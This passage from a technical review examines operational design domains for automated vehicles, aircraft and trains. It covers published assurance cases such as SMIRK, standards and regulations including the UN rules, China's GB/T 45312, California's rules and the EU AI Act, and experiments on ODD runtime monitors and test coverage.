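The process ends in a decision for or against assurance, and engineers repeat it when the software or the ODD changes. The labels in step 3 may be its most practical element, because without them nobody can tell whether a data set of a million images contains any of the rainy junctions in the ODD.

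The decision depends on numbers that have not yet been set. Coverage here is the share of possible scenarios that the engineers have tested, not a failure rate. Stettinger and colleagues offer several criteria for acceptable risk: risk as low as reasonably practicable, a system at least as safe as comparable ones, or a net reduction in traffic risk. They concede that a threshold is hard to set before deployment, without data from real use, and leave the metrics and thresholds to future harmonisation. Two assessors could therefore follow all six steps for the same system and reach opposite decisions. A yes-or-no decision also does not show whether the system passed easily or narrowly.

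Stettinger and colleagues do not apply the process to a working system. Their closest example is a "traffic jam chauffeur", a feature that drives in slow traffic. They use it to illustrate that a list of ODD attributes and competencies describes such a feature more clearly than its level of automation does.

### The seven requirements, one by one

Stettinger and colleagues present their approach as a way to meet all seven EU requirements, but give no specific metric for any of them. A stated domain can contribute much more to some of these requirements than to others.

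| Requirement | What a stated domain contributes | What it leaves open | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Tells operators when to refuse or stop the system | Whether they can react in time | Partial |
| Technical robustness and safety | Sets the conditions for tests, monitors and fallbacks | Failures inside the domain and unlisted conditions | Direct |
| Privacy and data governance | Shows which conditions the data must cover | Consent, storage and access to personal data | Weak |
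| Transparency | Gives users and regulators the limits in writing | Why the system produced a particular output | Direct |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Can list the groups of people that tests must include | How large a difference in error rates is acceptable | Partial |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Can keep the system out of some harmful settings | Energy use, jobs and wider social effects | Weak |
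| Accountability | Gives investigators a written limit to compare with events | Who is liable | Partial |

The requirements can also conflict. To check that a vehicle detects people of every skin colour and people with disabilities, testers need images labelled with those characteristics, which are sensitive personal data. A more complete ODD could therefore improve fairness but make privacy harder to protect.

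### A complete case for an empty country road

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) completed an assurance case and published it in full. The case covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for cars. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the team warns that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages are to define the scope of the case, set safety requirements for the learned component, specify and collect data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with its own argument, and the method calls for 34 items of evidence and documentation in total. The first and last stages both use a description of the operating environment as an input.

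Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal ODD, but the resulting safety case was still large. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear lane markings and no other traffic. It is daytime, the weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

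When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and two further checks pass, the car brakes at full power. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range used in most of the performance requirements. One of these requirements is that the component report a false pedestrian in at most 0.1% of images within that range.

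The team then wrote 20 requirements for the data, under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The images must show roads that match the ODD, which excludes heavy snowfall. They must include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, from all angles and at distances from 10 to 100 metres. The team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and generated 616 scenarios with each. The pedestrian moves at 1 to 4 metres per second in every scenario, so none contains a person standing still, although the data requirements include that case.

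One of the two further checks guards against out-of-distribution inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The team trained it only on images from the development data, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. If the reconstruction error is large, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake. A rejected object stays rejected, so one mistaken rejection can prevent SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian at any later point in the encounter.

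The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not distinguish a cone or a cube from so much background. The final version processes only the area around a detected object, and only when the object is at least 10 metres away, because results at closer range were unreliable. SMIRK's safeguard therefore screens for strange objects but no longer for weather or light outside the ODD.

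The verification data included 158,066 images at distances of up to 80 metres. The safeguard greatly reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

| Result within 80 metres | Detector alone | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| False positives per image | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

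The detector alone exceeds the 0.1% limit on false positives, and the safeguard brings the rate well below that limit. But with the safeguard, SMIRK misses about nine more pedestrians for every false positive it avoids. This may still be a reasonable tradeoff because, as Borg and colleagues point out, a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do almost nothing about a car that brakes hard for no reason.

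The SMIRK team concludes that the system meets all its requirements, but whether it meets one of them is doubtful. The team first requires at least 99% of runs of five images to contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. When reporting results, it compares the measured failure rate of 2.3% with a limit of 3%. With the safeguard switched on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the original 1% limit.

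A single figure, a male construction worker, also accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the 2,762 misses the safeguard adds across all distances. The ODD's list of pedestrians includes construction workers, so he was inside the domain. But the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, and the autoencoder may have rejected him because of his work clothes. The overall miss rate stays within its limit and does not show how unevenly the added misses are distributed.

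Tests of the whole system went better. The team used pairwise coverage to reduce 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all of them, including the four with the construction worker, and it never braked for an object in 13 further scenarios. Two of the 25 ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99 metres per second. Both counted as passes because the test required only that braking begin. Both were also within the ODD, which permits situations where the required response comes too late.

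The number of images overstates how much evidence there is. The full verification set has 208,884 images but only three human figures (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker), and almost nothing in the scenery varies except the clouds, so most of the images are nearly repeats. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears in the simulation unless they put it there, which leaves little variety in what the detector must learn to ignore. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. With the safeguard on, SMIRK misses 22% of pedestrians who are partly cut off by the edge of the image.

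### From flight limits to data requirements

Aircraft engineers already divide an aircraft's operating conditions among its parts. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this practice to machine learning, giving a learned component and the model inside it separate ODDs. In the paper's example, a component for take-off must work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at zero feet and the component has to handle lower altitudes in some other way.

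They then sort the data that the component could encounter, and attach requirements to each category.

| Category | Example at take-off | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary speed and altitude | Show that the model generalises to new data of this kind |
| Edge or corner case | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Test the extremes and monitor for them |
| Outlier | A heavy cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5 | Keep it from the model, and check whether the ODD is too narrow |
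| Inlier | An altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 | Compare independent inputs |
| Novelty | Normal readings in unusually warm air | Look for missing ODD parameters during design |

The last category comes from an incomplete ODD. The two limits in the example leave out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model then receives a reading that is within its limits and looks ordinary, and gives a response meant for different conditions. Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect such data in operation, because engineers would have put the relevant feature in the ODD if they had known to look for it.

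This argument is convincing for a model whose only inputs are speed and altitude. It is weaker for one that uses camera images, because an image contains much more than the listed conditions, and an autoencoder could flag the oily lens.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to derive the ODD of a system's learned components from a description of the whole system, following draft guidance from the EU's aviation regulator. Engineers describe who will use the system and how, list its operating conditions, divide its functions among components, derive an ODD for each learned component, and then choose the model's design and inputs. The team tried this method on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of imminent collisions and uses neural networks to compress very large tables of advice.

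The derivation makes each limit traceable. For example, the whole system works between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that recommends climbing or descending needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time horizon is at most 60 seconds, so the relevant difference is at most 10,000 feet. Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes in their ODD for the network that recommends turns, compared with six in an earlier ODD for the same kind of system. The earlier ODD did not specify aircraft type, so the training data could have included helicopters.

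The framework's developers score it as fully meeting 8 of the 11 requirements they took from the regulator's guidance and partly meeting the other three. They say this is not enough for a complete assurance case.

Some entries in their ODD are convenient assumptions that can matter a great deal. The ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, in line with earlier research, and the satellite positioning error to zero. Strictly, this excludes every flight with a human pilot. Two aircraft flying head-on at the maximum of 600 knots each come about 3 kilometres closer during a five-second reaction time.

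The ODD also has a column for the distribution of each attribute, which a reliability estimate needs. Werner and colleagues fill it in only for attributes that never vary, and say the rest must wait until the data have been collected. But they also describe the ODD as a blueprint for collecting those data. If engineers copy the distributions from whatever data they gathered, the data will automatically match the ODD, so the match won't be evidence that the data represent real flights.

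Werner and colleagues acknowledge that a table of separate ranges cannot express limits that depend on each other or on time. In the take-off example, Kaakai and colleagues allow zero speed and an altitude of 15,000 feet, but exclude the combination because no runway is that high. A table with one row for speed and another for altitude would include it, so testers would have to cover a situation that never occurs. In other cases the unwanted combination might be possible and dangerous.

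### What the reader has to take on trust

Borg and colleagues published the SMIRK assurance case with the code, the test reports and 185 gigabytes of data, so anyone who compares the requirements with the results can find the limit that changed from 1% to 3%. A published assurance case can show that each claim has evidence behind it and let outsiders judge whether that evidence is strong enough.

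An assurance case cannot show that its claims were the right ones to make. SMIRK must detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. The team took this figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it for feasibility and again in system tests. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries, so a system could meet it comfortably and still hurt more people than the public would accept.

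The case also relies on the driver and on other systems in the car. Borg and colleagues treat a missed pedestrian as controllable because the driver can brake, but their simulation does not model the driver, who might be distracted. They also assume that other systems will handle large animals and other hazards that SMIRK ignores.

Experts must still judge whether the ODD is complete. Werner and colleagues assign this check to specialists, who review the attributes and compare them with standards and additional data sets. In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues noted that aviation standards did not yet include a rigorous process for validating a learned component's ODD or verifying that the data cover it.

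That makes it important to know who the experts were and how independent they were. Engineers from a separate company led the verification of SMIRK's model, which they had no part in developing. But the paper's first three authors decided in an online meeting that SMIRK met the main system-level requirements. The industrial partners were also so worried about liability that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what. Although readers can rerun the tests, they often cannot find out which company was responsible for a particular judgement.

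## What standards and laws require, and why

Assurance cases leave some of the hardest judgements to experts. Standards and laws record what experts from regulators, companies and universities have agreed on. Those for cars, aircraft and trains now all call for a statement of the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The company that builds the system normally writes this statement. These standards and laws differ greatly in legal force.

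| Document | Field | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | Road | Voluntary | Published in 2023 |
| GB/T 45312-2025 | Road, China | Voluntary | In effect since February 2025 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Road, EU | Binding | In force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Road | Template for national rules | Adopted in June 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Road | Binding on countries that apply it | Countries may object until late January 2027 |
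| California's deployment rules | Road, California | Binding | Adopted in April 2026 |
| EASA's AI guidance | Aviation, EU | Guidance | Formal rules proposed in November 2025 |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Rail | Voluntary | Published in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General | Binding | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

ISO 34503 gives road engineers a common format for ODDs. It arranges conditions in a hierarchy under the usual three categories and sets out how to write an ODD with them. The format is meant for manufacturers, insurers and local governments, all of whom need to know where a vehicle might operate. The standard does not specify how wide an ODD should be or how safe the vehicle must be inside it.

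### The UN rules

The UN's rules on automated driving come in two versions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can choose to adopt through its own rules. Both versions apply only to systems that can do all the driving within a defined ODD, which means Level 3 and above.

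According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other traffic. They must then present a safety case, also called an assurance case, to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The template sets no numerical performance requirements. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the UN forum in March that both drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after deployment than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

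Without fixed tests, the ODD largely determines which evidence a regulator can ask for. A manufacturer that excludes snow from the ODD has little reason to show how its car drives in snow. Proposed guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests at the boundary of the ODD or outside it. Those tests would produce some evidence about the conditions developers usually have the least data on.

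UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the forum had adopted the rules, partly to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public. The vote established the template, but the binding regulation needs another step. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the binding regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. About 60 countries participate, according to The Japan News' *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026), so roughly 13 would have to object to block it.

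The drafters have also had to decide what belongs in an ODD. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a company could move into a new area without changing its ODD if the area falls within the existing limits and the company has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or behaviour there differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the company would have to amend its safety case. An earlier proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), explains that behaviour is mentioned separately because an ODD does not define it. Koopman and Fratrik, by contrast, list social norms among the things an ODD should cover.

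Suppose a driverless taxi moves from a city where drivers stop for pedestrians to one where they seldom do. The taxi may still be inside its ODD on the UN drafters' view, but outside it on Koopman and Fratrik's. This matters because a runtime monitor checks only the conditions included in the ODD.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles. According to a summary by the French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2022), the driving system must be able to drive in the conditions its ODD defines while obeying the traffic law of the country it is in.

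### China adds the driver and the vehicle

A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over, so it loses its fallback if the driver falls asleep, even on a good road in good weather. If the ODD describes only the surroundings, all its conditions would still be met. China's GB/T 45312-2025 addresses this by adding the state of the occupants and the vehicle to the ODD, and calls the result an operational design *condition*.

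*自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* (车圈寻访社, 2026), an explainer from a Chinese motoring blog, gives examples of all three parts. The environment includes potholes, manhole covers, temporary roadworks and levels of visibility, such as 200 to 500 metres. The occupants' part includes the driver's attention, posture and seat belt. The vehicle's part includes its speed and the health of its sensors and maps.

The manufacturer must declare each listed condition "allowed" or "not allowed". The system must keep recognising an allowed condition and drive normally in it, and must refuse to start or exit safely in a condition that is not allowed. A manufacturer therefore can't leave potholes undeclared and decide after a crash whether they were part of the ODD.

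This works only for conditions on the list, and companies that must respond to the list helped write it. *GB/T 45312-2025 智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统设计运行条件* (天天值得买, 2026) names 24 drafting organisations, including Huawei, two universities and more than a dozen vehicle makers. These organisations know which conditions cause problems, but they also have an interest in which ones are listed.

China published a separate mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

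### California sets some limits itself

AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, praised the UN template's requirement to document an ODD but wanted stronger wording to keep vehicles inside it. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, already requires manufacturers to identify the ODD and certify that their vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside it.

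The manufacturer must certify that the car is designed not to drive itself outside its operational design domain, and must also describe how the system reacts if it ends up outside. The second requirement is needed because the certification covers only the car's design and can't guarantee that conditions will stay within the domain. Fog, for example, can form around a car that started its trip in clear air.

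Before applying to deploy ordinary cars, a company must test them for at least 50,000 miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles under a permit for testing with a driver and another 500,000 under a driverless permit, and many of these miles can be driven in other states. Only the clause on testing trucks with a driver adds that the miles must cover all conditions in which the system is intended to operate. None of these requirements specifies how many miles must be driven in rain, darkness or any other part of the ODD.

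Four American motorists together drive about 50,000 miles in a year. By the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 weld inspections, even 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that injuries occur less than once in about 17,000 miles. The requirement can expose a system that fails often, but the distance is far too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

California also sets some limits itself. Heavy autonomous trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on direct routes to places such as depots and charging stations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies this by the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores. The department had also wanted companies to submit every specific route and local road, but dropped this after they objected that the list would be burdensome to maintain. It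 will instead use the safety case and regular operating data to judge whether a system can handle its ODD.

Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the department can also tighten the limits after deployment, restricting a fleet's size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. Emergency officials can send a company a message marking an area to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out. The area where a car may drive at a given time can therefore be smaller than its ODD.

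### Aviation and rail

Aviation regulators turned to the ODD because of a different problem. Engineers build conventional flight software from written requirements and check the code against them. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so there is no comparable list of requirements to check it against. Werner (2025) explains in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore considers existing methods insufficient.

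In its guidance, EASA asks for a separate ODD for the learned component, like the ones for the collision-warning system PYCASX. The component must work as expected throughout that ODD, and developers also use it to select, collect and prepare their data. The ODD does part of what written requirements do for ordinary software. EASA prescribes no format, so Werner adapted the one in ISO 34503. EASA first formally proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026.

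Railway engineers have a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which sets out the steps in an ODD's life cycle and lists ten purposes for having one. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues quote one of these purposes, limit detection. Once engineers have defined an ODD, they can work out which sensors or other inputs the system needs to detect whether it is inside. If the ODD excludes dense fog, for example, the train needs some way of measuring visibility. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that the ten purposes would suit any AI system, and they hope that standard ODDs will make later changes cheaper to validate. They report that railways don't currently use AI in safety-critical functions, so there is no railway safety record to support this yet.

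The two fields disagree about whether the ODD or the data come first. EASA uses the ODD to guide data collection, while Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose a workflow in which engineers define the ODD after acquiring the right data. EASA's order seems safer, because if the data come first, a gap in the data can become a gap in the ODD, where no test will find it.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

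The EU's AI Act (2024) does not use the term ODD. It relies on a system's *intended purpose* and its *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside that purpose that a developer could expect from normal human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The table compares an ODD with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

| Question | With an ODD | Under the AI Act | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
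| What does the developer state? | The conditions in which the system is designed to function | The intended use, including its specific context and conditions | 3 |
| Where? | Usually in a technical description | In instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation | 3 |
| What must the data cover? | The listed conditions | The geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use | 10 |
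| What do tests measure? | Performance across the listed conditions | Performance against metrics and thresholds set in advance for the intended purpose | 9 |
| What about use outside the limits? | The system or a person carries out the fallback | The developer assesses the risks of foreseeable misuse beforehand | 9 |
| Who watches during operation? | Often the system itself | The organisation using it, following the instructions | 26 |

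The last two rows show the main difference. A shuttle that meets unexpected fog has left its ODD, although nobody has misused it. The Act covers this case only through its general duties on risk and robustness, and no clause requires the system to detect the fog and stop. The opposite happens when a commuter shuttle is used as an ambulance, which is misuse under the Act but inside the shuttle's ODD.

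The Act's approach suits systems that have no obvious set of physical conditions to list. Fog doesn't affect a tool that ranks job applicants, but the tool's developer can state which occupations, languages and countries it is for. A developer can write these limits as precisely as an ODD, but the Act doesn't require it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves most of the detail to each sector's own legislation.

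### Who answers for a crash outside the ODD

An ODD also marks where responsibility for driving can pass from a person to a system. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, explains that only an automated driving system may let the driver stop paying attention to the road, because by definition it can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD. An assistance system never replaces the driver, so the driver stays responsible throughout.

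The Chinese motoring blog argues that carmakers are responsible for traffic violations while a Level 3 system is active, so a manufacturer that declares the system's operating conditions is in effect promising to accept responsibility within them. But such a promise can also serve as a disclaimer for all other conditions, which is why people worry that manufacturers will write ODDs to limit their liability.

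An ODD that requires "clearly visible lane lines" is vague enough for a manufacturer to interpret it inconsistently. If a car hits a barrier where the lines are worn, the manufacturer could argue that the car was outside its ODD, even though it may have counted thousands of uneventful miles on equally worn roads as evidence that the system is safe inside it.

The defence that a car was outside its ODD is weaker than it looks for a Level 4 car, because the system itself has to handle leaving the ODD. If the car kept driving on a road outside its ODD, the manufacturer is in effect arguing that the monitor or the fallback failed, and it is responsible for those too. In California, the manufacturer would also have to explain why it certified that the car could not drive itself outside its ODD.

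The defence is more useful at Level 3, because a person is expected to take over. A manufacturer could draw the boundary so that the system hands back control just before the most difficult moments, and blame the driver for what follows. China's mandatory standard limits this to some extent by requiring a Level 3 system to manoeuvre the car into a state of minimal risk if the person doesn't take over.

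What buyers are told may also matter. Before first using an automated car in California, owners must accept an agreement certifying that they are fully aware of the system's capabilities and restrictions. The agreement could prevent accidents by teaching owners the limits, and a manufacturer could show it to a court as proof that the owner knew them. The AI Act counts advertising as part of a system's intended purpose, which would make it harder for a developer to promote a use in its commercials and exclude it in the manual.

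Recorded data can settle some of these disputes. California requires a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The data could show whether visibility was below 200 metres, if the car could measure it, but not whether lane lines were "clearly visible" until somebody defined that phrase. The best protection against a self-serving ODD is therefore to state its limits in measurable terms before anything goes wrong.

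### How much the agreement proves

The people who wrote these rules include regulators who will be blamed if they approve a dangerous vehicle and engineers who have to build safe ones. They keep asking for stated limits, which is decent evidence that experts consider an ODD necessary. The evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests, because the writers borrowed from one another.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a draft bill on automated vehicles, defines an ODD in almost the same words as SAE's J3016, which it cites. The German rail specification also describes a system "or feature thereof" that is "specifically designed to function" in a domain. China's representative told a UN working party in January that the country's regulation was based on the UN template, with more detailed provisions added. If SAE's definition omits something important, such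 as how often each condition occurs, documents that copy the definition will probably omit it too.

Some of the agreement is more independent than that. EASA wanted a way to specify data for learned components, a problem that doesn't depend on driverless cars. China's voluntary standard examines the usual concept and finds it too narrow. Both keep the idea of a stated domain for their own reasons.

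Another reason to write such rules is trade. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer could get a car approved in one country and sell it in dozens of others. A shared way of describing operating conditions would help with this even if it didn't prevent any crashes.

The reasons given for all these rules are arguments, not measurements of how an ODD affects a system's failure rate. Crash figures from before and after a rule takes effect would be hard to interpret, because regulators seldom change one thing at a time. California's 2026 rules, for example, cover ODDs along with testing mileage, remote staff, emergency response and the reporting of system failures. If crashes per mile fell the following year, that figure alone wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the ODD.

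## Experiments on performance inside the domain and on detecting exits

Some researchers have tested parts of the case for ODDs. They have compared a model's errors inside and outside an ODD, measured how much of an ODD a data set covers, and tested monitors that raise an alarm when conditions leave the ODD. Most of the experiments below come from aviation, where EASA asks developers for this kind of evidence in its guidance.

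### Twelve flights over mannequins

Before an air taxi lands, a person or a system has to check that nobody is standing on the pad. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a neural network for this task in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. They flew it on a six-rotor drone over an airfield, with mannequins in place of people. The network's ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. On half of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke at least one of these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

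The drone recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 mannequins in them by hand. They then measured *precision*, the share of the network's detections that were real mannequins, and *recall*, the share of mannequins that the network found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The network missed about half of the mannequins overall but only 13% of those inside the ODD. The gap between inside and outside is larger than this, because the overall figure includes the images from inside. If half of the mannequins were inside the ODD, for example, recall outside it would be about 0.15.

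This is good evidence that the conditions matter, but it shows little about where the limits should be. The flights outside the ODD went far outside it, and none tested conditions just past the limits, such as a height of 52 metres or a camera angle of 12 degrees. A limit of 60 metres might have worked just as well. The team chose the limits using the available training data and their engineering judgement, so we would expect the same result from any network far from its training data, even without written limits.

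The sample is also smaller than it looks. All twelve flights followed the same waypoints, so many of the images are near-duplicates. Of the six flights planned within the three numerical limits, one had no mannequins and another ended after two minutes because of a power problem.

### A boundary that made little difference

A test on runway images had a very different result. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a model to find the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires the aircraft to be in an approach cone, which limits its distance from the runway, its path and its angles. For instance, the aircraft may roll by at most 10 degrees. The ODD also requires clear daylight, standard markings and a single, fully visible runway.

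The researchers tested the model on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in its training data. The model had to draw a box around the runway, and they counted a picture as an error if the overlap between this box and the true box was less than 70% of their combined area. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures.

A monitor then compared the aircraft's recorded position and angles with the cone and rejected every picture from outside it. It rejected 20.5% of the set, made up of 4.6% that the model had got wrong and 15.9% that it had got right. The model's error rate was therefore about 22% outside the cone (4.6/20.5) and 20% inside it (15.6/79.5). With only about 450 pictures outside the cone, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

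The two results are compatible if performance falls off gradually. The drone team deliberately flew far beyond their limits, while the runway pictures from outside the landing cone were probably close to its edge, because the generator that made them takes positions in the cone as its input. A boundary separates good performance from bad only if performance changes sharply there. Engineers can check this by testing just inside and just outside the boundary.

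About 77% of the model's errors were inside the cone. Even a perfect ODD monitor would have missed all of them, so for this model, reducing errors inside the ODD matters much more than detecting exits from it.

### Data sets built to match an ODD

The runway pictures come from LARD, a public data set. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, explain how LARD's designers defined its ODD. They began with the approach cone, then required a single target runway because a model that only detects objects can hardly choose between two parallel ones. Finally, they restricted the ODD to clear daylight because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.

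The last limit came from the simulation tools, not from what an aircraft or a model can do, and the team no longer needed it after they added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render weather. They were still right to state the limit while it applied, because nobody had trained or tested the system for rain, and an ODD that claimed all weather would have hidden this from users.

Cappi and colleagues wanted the data to come from a suitable source, cover the ODD, match the expected distributions and have accurate labels. To check the distributions, they compared the training set with the test set and found that the position of the runway and the shape of its bounding box were similar in both. This is evidence that the training set matches the ODD only if the test set represents the ODD faithfully, which they assumed. They left the comparison between synthetic and real images for future work,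 and they did not test a model.

They also plotted the aircraft positions and found that the training set spanned the whole cone. Dario and colleagues later checked each picture and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures (64%) were inside the cone. The two findings are compatible because data can cover an entire ODD and also include many pictures from outside it. Dario and colleagues removed the pictures from outside before training their model.

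A newer version of the data set tests the effect of the image source, which the ODD leaves out. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) produced about 110,000 pictures from five sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators. They gave every source the same kind of scenario file, with the aircraft's position, its angles and the time of day. They then trained eleven detectors on different combinations of sources. The detector trained only on the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others. The one trained on all five sources had the best average score.

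All five sources have the same written ODD but differ in things it doesn't mention, such as ground texture, lighting and the detail of nearby buildings. This gives experimental support to the worry about conditions that nobody listed. It is also unclear how well any of these detectors would work with a real camera, whose images could meet every written condition and still look unlike all five sources.

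### How much of an ODD the tests reach

EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD, but its guidance does not settle how to measure coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method and apply it to VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 steps, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60, giving 192,000 combinations.

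They then checked which combinations occurred in 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. Only 6,455 did, or 3.4%. An even spread would have put about 10 rows in every combination, but the combinations that did occur had an average of about 305 rows each.

Many of the 192,000 combinations cannot lead to a collision, so the team excluded them. If *τ* is the time left in seconds, the largest difference in altitude that still matters, in feet, is

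*h*ₘₐₓ(*τ*) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3*τ*)

where 100 feet counts as a near collision, 53.3 feet per second is the fastest the aircraft can climb or descend, and 1,500 feet is the ODD's own limit. With 10 seconds left, an aircraft 700 feet above is no threat, because the gap can shrink by only 533 feet. The team also excluded cases in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

This left 76,416 combinations, of which the simulations had reached 2,001, or 2.6%. Coverage fell because more than two thirds of the combinations reached earlier were among the harmless ones. Stefani and colleagues expected a low figure, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of the other 74,415 combinations is more useful than the coverage figure, because engineers can turn them into new tests.

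The method counts a combination as covered after a single data point, even if the system gave the wrong advice there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also simplified the problem by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the system's previous advice. Including both variables would have raised the initial number of combinations from 192,000 to over 55 million. Without them, engineers could mark a combination as covered and miss a fault in it that occurs only after an instruction to climb.

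*Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) uses recorded traffic to estimate the likelihood of each value of a scenario's parameters. Its criteria for accepting a vehicle combine the share of the parameter space that tests have covered with the uncertainty that comes from dividing continuous quantities into steps. Unlike crash rates, these figures are available before deployment. Stefani and colleagues object that Weissensteiner's earlier method for choosing scenarios does not account for complex interactions between parameters.

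The two approaches serve different purposes, as random and deliberately chosen tests do. Weighting by likelihood gives a better picture of everyday risk, while a strict count makes testers less likely to skip a rare but deadly encounter. Stefani and colleagues did not test whether higher coverage leads to fewer failures.

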